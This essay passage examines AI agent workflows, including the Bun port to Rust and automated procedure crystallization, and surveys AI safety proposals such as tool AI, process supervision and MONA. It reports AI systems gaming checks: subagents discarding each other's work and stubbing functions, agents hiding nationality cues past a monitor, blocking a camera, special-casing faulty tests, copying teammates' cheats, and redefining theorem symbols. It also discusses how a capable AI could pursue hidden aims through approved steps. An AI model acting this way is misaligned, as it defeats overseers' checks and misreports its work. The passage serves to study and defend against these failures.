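The best-documented use of dynamic workflows is the port of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days with some 50 dynamic workflows and up to 64 Claudes at once. He puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so his account is not neutral. Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that the port works. In July, he found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program, which runs on Bun.

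Sumner's account makes it fairly clear who decided what:

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to port Bun, to which language, and whether to do it all at once | Sumner |
| How patterns in Zig should translate into Rust | Sumner and Claude, in about three hours of conversation |
| That one Claude writes, two review and one applies the corrections | Sumner's design, which the scripts carried out |
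| Which file, error or failing test comes next | The scripts |
| How to translate each function, and whether a translation is correct | The subagents |
| Whether to merge the result | Sumner |

Claude wrote the scripts, but much of their structure came from Sumner. One request he quotes specifies the steps for working out how long each piece of data must stay in memory: read every field, propose an answer, have two reviewers attack it, apply their feedback and save the result. The port therefore shows that Claude can turn an experienced engineer's process into code and run it on a huge scale, but it is weaker evidence that Claude could have designed the process.

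The early problems arose inside the steps, while the loops ran as written. About two minutes into the first full run, subagents began using version-control commands that set aside or discarded one another's work. Later, when the goal was to get the code to compile, some put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile.

Sumner dealt with this by having Claude ban the harmful commands in the subagents' instructions. He also told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. These were only rules in prompts. For tests that could use up the machine's memory, he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system impose a limit.

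Sumner merged the port once every test passed on every platform, though Anthropic's launch post gives the pass rate as 99.8%. The tests existed before the port and didn't depend on Bun's programming language, so the subagents had to meet a standard they hadn't written. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one case, the original code stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, but the new code used a placeholder of 64. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A comment beside the value marked it as temporary, but two reviewers and more than a million test assertions didn't catch it.

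No one could carefully read the million lines that the port added. Sumner read many of them next to the original, and otherwise checked that the reviewing subagents were catching real differences.

### Turning repeated runs into code

A model can also write control flow gradually, from a record of what has worked. Larson did this by hand when he turned a model-led agent for security alerts into a script. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system at Microsoft that does most of it automatically for faults in a cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault, and the system converts procedures that keep working into code. Malik defines three types of execution:

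| Type | What decides the steps | Repeatability | Tokens per run | Main requirements for moving down a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-led | The agent, within limits, with human approval for changes | About 50% | 10,000 to 50,000 | Ten successful runs, no safety violations, and the same actions in 90% of runs |
| Hybrid | Code, with a model to interpret or classify | About 90% | 1,000 to 5,000 | Fifty successful runs, 99% consistent classifications, and human review of the new rules |
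| Deterministic | Code alone | 100% | None | |

Over eight months, the deterministic share of runs rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% were hybrid, and 25% still relied on an agent. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending fell by more than 40%. Malik didn't run a controlled comparison, but the drop in cost per incident is plausible because, at the token counts in the table, the new mix uses about 72% fewer tokens per incident than agents alone would.

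The first requirement is quite weak. A procedure that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row and a 0.5% chance of succeeding fifty times. Malik acknowledges that the system may promote a procedure too early, which is one reason it can also move procedures back up the table. In one case, an update to some network equipment changed its output format, and a deterministic procedure could no longer read the output. The system returned that step to a model, then restored the procedure to full code control after a series of clean runs.

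Malik argues that a procedure becomes safer as it moves into code, because people can check the code before it runs. This is right for the cases the code covers. But the equipment update was an easy case, because the procedure visibly failed. If an update kept the format but changed what one of the numbers meant, the code could keep making the wrong repair, and the procedure wouldn't go back to a model until a test or a person caught the error.

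Control flow can also move into the model's weights. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) starts with a flowchart, generates conversations that follow every path through it, and trains a model on them. The model then follows the procedure without an outside program. People can still read the flowchart, but no code forces the model to follow it.

### Judgment stored in code

Malik's system removes the model once a procedure is stable, which raises the question of what happens to the model's judgment. A November 2026 study by Fu, Qi and colleagues, *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, lets us trace this in detail. Qi also led the work on LLM-as-Code. The team entered an agent in GLEE, a competition with three kinds of economic game. In bargaining, two players divide a sum. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price.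 In persuasion, a seller recommends products to a buyer who may not know their quality.

A program chose the agent's moves and stayed fixed during each game. Between games, GPT-5.5 studied the records and revised the program. The program's history contains 725 versions, and the agent finished first in the competition.

For part of this history, the program could also call a second model, Grok-4.6, to choose among legal moves. Grok-4.6 returned a valid answer for 189 of 2,468 recorded actions (7.66%) in an early period and 44 of 54,711 (0.080%) in a later one. These figures exclude failed calls, and the records for the two periods aren't equally complete.

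The revisions moved few real decisions from the judge to code, because they mostly removed a second opinion that almost always matched the program's choice. The judge changed the program's move only twice in the early period and eight times in the later one. Nearly all its early answers concerned whether to buy in the persuasion game, and it agreed with the program in 184 of those 185 cases.

GPT-5.5 had already put the judgment into the program. In one bargaining game, for example, the agent's program rejected the opponent's offer of a 44% share in round one, then accepted the same share in round seven. The next version accepted 43% or more in any round up to the sixth. GPT-5.5 had to judge that the early rejection was a mistake and that 43% was a sensible threshold, after which the program only had to compare each offer with that threshold.

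This worked because the state of a game is mostly a short list of numbers and past moves. Such a game is close to the world that Hart thought mechanical rules would suit. The customer's message about the kettle is harder to reduce to such a list. When the program reacted to wording, the result was sometimes worse. One version had a rule that could accept an offer because the opponent's message called it final, and a later revision removed that rule.

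Stored judgment is easier to inspect. Under the rules for the persuasion game, the seller recommends low-quality products until it makes its first sale, and in a later version it also tries to sell them once the buyer trusts it. The competition rewards only a player's own earnings, so we might expect a successful program to do this. Someone who objected to this behavior could find the rule and delete it. If a model made the same choice afresh in each game, that person would have to infer the policy from many separate recommendations.

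### Strong models building for weak ones

The August 2026 study *AI4AI at Test-Time* measured how much judgment a strong model can store for a weaker one. The strong model used 195 practice questions to write a scaffold for the weaker model. The researchers tested the result on 3,900 questions about what the people in short stories believe or want. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold and 91.2% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 wrote. A scaffold designed by people scored 93.9%.

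The builder could write code that answered a question without calling the weaker model, and scaffolds that did this more often tended to score higher. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out in advance how to answer the questions and wrote a scaffold whose rules answered practically all of them. The scaffold scored 87.9%, and the weaker model contributed almost nothing to that score.

The gains were largest where a simple rule gives the answer. On one benchmark, the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change, and the best scaffolds answered almost every question correctly. Another benchmark asks about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla believes. With the eight strongest scaffolds, accuracy fell from 99.9% on questions with no nesting to 70.0% at the deepest level. Inferring people's goals from their actions was also difficult, with 68% accuracy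 on the hardest type of question.

A stronger target model, Gemini-3.5-flash, gained less. Five builders raised its score from 76.1% to 87.1% on average, but nearly all the improvement came from the benchmark with the simple rule, and every builder made the model worse on at least one benchmark. One logical error in a rule could change a benchmark score by tens of percentage points.

### Checking a model's design

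All these systems make some choices in advance, when there is time to test them. Sumner tried the translation process on three files before running it on 1,448. In the scaffold study, a scaffold's best score on the practice questions predicted its final score to within two percentage points on average. This is strong evidence for testing a model's design beforehand, at least when the practice cases resemble the real ones.

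The bitter lesson is also a weaker objection to workflows when a model writes them, because a better model can write better code. Scaffolds built by Opus 4.7 averaged 71.1% when it reasoned briefly and 85.6% when it reasoned at length.

The same kind of system now writes the rules, works under them and often checks the results. Anthropic's remedy is to give these roles separate conversations. In the Bun port, Sumner gave each reviewer only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and told it to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught an error that would have freed the same memory twice.

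A reviewer that starts in a fresh conversation doesn't see the author's reasoning, but it still has the blind spots that every copy of the model shares. Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of bugs. If two reviewers' mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%. But if half of the bugs each one misses are bugs that no copy would notice, two reviewers miss about 11%, and adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 10%. Nobody has published such figures for the Bun reviewers, so we don't know which case is closer to theirs.

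Tests have the same weakness when a model writes them. Fu and colleagues report that 493 of 527 revisions to the game strategy also changed tests, which helps catch accidental damage. But one revision made the bargaining program accept a low offer it used to reject, and also changed the expected answer in two existing tests. The new answer may well have been better, but the tests couldn't establish that because they recorded whatever the current strategy was supposed to do. The competition ratings were a more independent check, and in negotiation they fell from 2,923 to 1,844 before recovering to 2,762.

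People can review the code independently, but this takes judgment too. The script that audits route files has two weaknesses in a few lines, and a reviewer will notice them only by asking where the list of files came from and what happens to failed audits. Longer programs are much harder to review. The final bargaining program makes about 38 strategic checks for each action, and a reader could understand each one without knowing whether they add up to a sensible strategy. *Claude Code dynamic workflows* also points out that a user can save a script for reuse without testing it, so one person's approval may be the only check it gets.

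That makes it important to keep some limits outside the code the model writes. If the online shop asked Claude to write its refund workflow, staff might overlook a faulty branch in the code. A payment tool that Claude couldn't edit would still limit total refunds on an order to £50 unless more was approved.

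## What separation could do for AI safety

A payment limit protects a shop from a model that makes a mistake or acts on a dishonest customer's claims. Some AI researchers worry about a more serious case, in which a system much more capable than its developers pursues aims they never intended. Since 2012, several have proposed keeping the intelligence in bounded parts, such as a program that gives advice but never acts on it.

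### Systems that only give answers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this proposal in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He asked why the institute assumed that such an AI would be an agent. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays the best route, and the user decides whether to take it.

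The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints Karnofsky's argument, which describes both a tool and an agent as programs with two instructions. Each first calculates which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can keep the two instructions apart, they can build the tool without the agent. Karnofsky thought a tool would sometimes be wrong but would have no reason to deceive anyone. He also expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because nearly all software already did. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted that the institute hadn't clearly answered the argument.

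Part of the prediction came true. A language model still only produces text, but the code in an agent loop supplies the missing instruction, and AI companies now sell many products that work this way.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would suggest theories that fit the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of each answer. The system could help human researchers, or act as a guardrail for agents that other people build by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it.

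A guardrail of this kind would be much more flexible than a payment limit, because it could account for the circumstances of each action. It would also depend on the model's judgment, and someone would have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable.

### Systems built from limited parts

Other proposals let AI act but give each part a limited job. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questioned the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind with goals. Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) treat AI research as a set of tasks that AI can gradually automate. Technology would then improve faster and faster, producing a large collection of services that could together do whatever a general AI could, including developing new services. Drexler, quoted on the EA Forum, sees agents as one class of product among these services rather than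 a "necessary engine of progress".

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler concluded that this model fits reality quite well, although language models were very different from what he had expected. Large coding jobs now look somewhat like collections of services, with one subagent writing code and another reviewing it. But the same general-purpose language model often does both. Its role is narrow because of its prompt and tools, so a developer can't assume that its abilities are narrow too.

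Ought, a non-profit research group, wanted people to supervise the reasoning of AI systems. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) places these systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people divide a task into steps they understand and directly supervise the reasoning in each one. Developers train an outcome-based system as a whole to produce good final results. In one of Ought's examples, a process-based business adviser learns to recommend decisions that look sensible beforehand to a human supervisor, who evaluates them with the help of AI tools, while an outcome-based adviser learns from the decisions that turned out to make money.

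Ought gave two reasons to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. Process supervision works when outcomes aren't available, as with long-range forecasts, and it avoids training a powerful system to game whatever measure its developers chose. Drexler's services fall somewhere between process and outcome supervision, since each has a clear role but learns from outcomes.

Ought built Elicit, an assistant for reviewing scientific literature, on this principle, and Elicit became a separate company in 2023. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a model for grading maths solutions was much more reliable when it learned from feedback on each step, though OpenAI didn't know how far this would apply outside mathematics. But AI companies now also train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, which moves those agents towards the outcome-based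 end.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, wanted to build "predictably boundable systems". Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) argues that this would be much simpler than directly aligning a general AI's aims with what people want. The company gave few technical details because it thought most other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. A later page on Conjecture's website describes building AI from components, using language models sparingly, and automating real workflows before moving on to harder ones. This engineering advice is close to what Qi and colleagues recommend for tasks with a known structure.

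### Competition from agents

All five proposals give something up, so a developer who ignores them may build a more useful product. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be both cheaper and more intelligent than tools.

The argument about the drawbacks of human review starts from the idea that people want results. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a means of arriving somewhere. People are also slow. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process, and the reviewer holds the AI back more as it improves. Reviewers also lose their skills when they mostly approve what a program suggests. In chess, teams of people and programs once benefited from having the human choose between suggested moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

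Branwen's less obvious argument is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, so it should learn more than a system limited to whatever people provide. An agent can also behave like a tool by taking no action, so with enough experience to learn when to hold back, it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

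Karnofsky had already replied to parts of this. He argued that a tool can recommend what data to collect, and that people can let it collect some kinds automatically once they have seen that this is safe. He accepted that someone might build an agent to gain power over rivals, but he thought a person reckless enough to do that would probably ignore any theory of how to build safe agents, so the remedy was to stop such people.

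Branwen's argument about cost has largely held up. Model-led agents now dominate software repair, where a fixed process was among the best methods in 2024. The argument about intelligence is a weaker case against restrictions because it groups together choices with very different risks. For example, Branwen counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine as an action. This choice may well improve the answer, but it can't pay anyone or delete anything. A developer could let a system choose what to read and calculate while requiring approval for actions with outside effects. Nobody has measured how much of an agent's advantage such a system would keep.

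### Steps that add up to an agent

Early commenters on Karnofsky's argument pointed out that people can use tools to build agents. A short program can query a tool for the best action, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. The system will keep acting to increase whatever measure the program specifies, even if no single answer contains a long-term goal.

This can happen in an ordinary workflow. Suppose a subscription company has one model step that predicts which customers will cancel and another that writes messages to them. Code tracks which messages reduce cancellations and passes the best ones back to the writing step as examples. After thousands of rounds, the workflow might settle on messages that make cancelling sound harder than it is. The developer didn't ask for this, and the writing step only imitated its examples.

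Keeping the control flow in code helps because someone can find the line that feeds results back into the prompt and see what it rewards. An autonomous agent may pursue the same measure with no trace of it outside the model's reasoning. Even when the control flow is in code, a reader who finds the line still has to realise that "fewer cancellations" could reward misleading messages.

### Aims inside a permitted step

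A model might also pursue an aim of its own through steps that everyone has approved. Steven Byrnes raises this objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, with the example of an AI that develops a cheaper laser sensor for cars. The AI thinks privately, prints a proposed step, carries it out, then thinks about the next. People check a random sample of the proposals and use their verdicts to train the AI.

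The printed steps leave out the AI's thinking, although they look like a complete account of what it is doing. If the AI thinks for five hours and then proposes an email, the auditor sees only the email. An AI with other aims could look for an email that serves those aims and that the auditor would approve. Limits on its permissions would still apply, but most permissions leave plenty of choice.

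Developers could allow an AI much less private thinking, too little to form an elaborate plan. Byrnes accepts that this would remove the worry but doubts that the AI could then do much useful work. Inventing a better sensor takes foresight and planning, and an AI that can do that can also plan other things.

Byrnes sees one benefit in supervising an AI's steps. If training never rewards the AI for what happens in the world after it acts, then training can't teach it that gaining money or influence leads to a better score. The AI might still develop longer-term preferences by accident. Thinking about how a project will turn out helps it predict what an auditor will like, so training may strengthen a concern with the future. That concern could look harmless until the AI meets a situation unlike any in its training.

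### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this benefit into a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tested it. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where an agent takes more than one step to get a high score in a way the designer wouldn't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises the reward now plus all the rewards it expects later:

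```
ordinary training:  reward now + expected later rewards
MONA:               reward now + overseer's approval now
```

The agent can therefore learn to make a poor or puzzling move now because it sets up a large reward ten steps later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that make sense to the overseer in advance. The overseer must approve the action without seeing its outcome, since approval based on the outcome would bring the later rewards back in.

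Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small settings:

| Task | What ordinary training taught the agent | What MONA taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write very simple tests, which bad code could pass | To write better tests, and code that did better on hidden tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version | To hint at the nationality in the tone of the rewrite | To make decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
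| Push one box into a hole in front of a camera | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

The loan task is a two-step workflow that shows a danger for workflows in general. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model deciding on the loan saw only a rewritten version of the application. After ordinary training, the rewrite described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the decision reflected that difference. The steps still ran in the prescribed order, and the monitor hardly ever detected a violation.

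Farquhar and colleagues then tried a version of MONA that based approval on how an unchanging copy of the model finished the task, scoring the copy's decision. The agent again learned to pass on the nationality. So a developer who trains the steps of a workflow on its final results may train them to work together in ways nobody intended, even if code fixes their order and each has a narrow job. To keep the steps separate, the developer also has to train them separately.

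### What MONA costs and leaves out

MONA can't teach an agent a good strategy that the overseer wouldn't recognise. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct reward hacking.

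Nobody has measured how much this reduces an agent's performance on realistic work. Byrnes expects the reduction to be very large for advanced AI, because the agent would care only about how its next proposal looked, not whether the project succeeded. It would also have little reason to take a step if the auditor lacked the months of background needed to see its value.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites published results for a neural-network agent on the box-pushing task. Ordinary training led to the camera trick in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the rates were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version still produced no hacking, but the agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. These trial runs had at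 most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have had time to learn. The result shows that an agent can avoid cheating by failing at the task, but it doesn't measure how much performance would be lost with a realistic overseer.

Chatbot training already resembles MONA in one way. *MONA Three Month Later* points out that people usually rate a chatbot's responses one at a time, so the model has little to gain from setting up a later reward. Training agents on whole tasks removes that protection.

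MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, without writing easy tests first. It could also have tried to make an action look better to the overseer than it was.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the same single-step cheat in groups of agents. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to recognise particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem.

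When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions that said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents' instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap could come from the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead its teammates to cheat too. But Vaid also deliberately placed cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with the main model, GPT-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1.

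Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't.

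Warnings from other agents worked better when they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat. With the same warning, 82% cheated if the record showed that it had.

These were all programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments used a single model. *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (The Next Web, September 2026) suggests that the effect isn't limited to that setting. It describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The checks on the Riemann proof ruled out this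 kind of trick.

### What this means for systems with many model steps

Calculations about long workflows often assume that steps go wrong independently. Suppose ten agents work one after another, each with a 4% chance of cheating. If they can't see one another's work, a run will contain 0.4 cheats on average. If each can see all the earlier work, and one accepted cheat raises the chance to 94% for later agents, the average rises to about 1.9. In both cases, about two-thirds of runs contain no cheating. But when cheating spreads, a run with any cheating contains between five and six cheats on average, instead of about one.

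A reviewer step may not solve this, because many workflows send rejected work back with comments or keep it in a shared folder, and Vaid's results suggest that later agents may copy it.

Code that controls the workflow can help stop cheating from spreading, because it decides what each step reads. A developer could have it remove rejected work from the record, or wait for hidden tests before marking anything as accepted. Vaid recommends the hidden tests but hasn't yet checked whether removing rejected work stops the spread. Starting a new conversation for each task also seems to help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

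In this case, separating the steps could make a system safer by controlling what each step can read. A workflow that fixes the order of ten steps but lets them all read one shared record would get little of this benefit.

### Teaching judgment instead of removing it

The models Vaid tested responded very differently to the same rule and record. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid thinks training may partly explain this. If so, developers could try to improve the model's judgment instead of designing a structure that needs less of it.

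The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, a public statement of how Claude should act and why, describes the same trade-off between rules and judgment that Hart saw in law. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to spot and are harder to argue a model out of, but says they can't anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on values and judgment, and keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

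OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organises the company's guidance for its models around five values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to what people intend. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed advice on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. It kept firm boundaries and human oversight, and neither company has tried to do without rules.

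The hard part is getting a model to act on such a document. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compares ways of doing this on older Claude models. Training one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to almost zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, although advising someone is quite different from facing the choice oneself. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

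These results suggest that a model can learn reasons that apply beyond its training examples. They also show that a developer could easily be misled, because the training that copied the test would have looked successful to anyone who ran only that test. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about such training overall, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

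Vaid's study contains a possible example. It cites *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Opus 5.5 may have a perfect record in Vaid's study because it is a better model, but the two studies used different set-ups, so that record is limited evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

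A model's good behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations, which gives developers a practical reason to keep steps narrow even if they would rather rely on the model's judgment. If a model only labels refund requests, a shop can test it on the kind of message it will receive. But an agent that spends weeks on open-ended research will face situations that its developers never tested.
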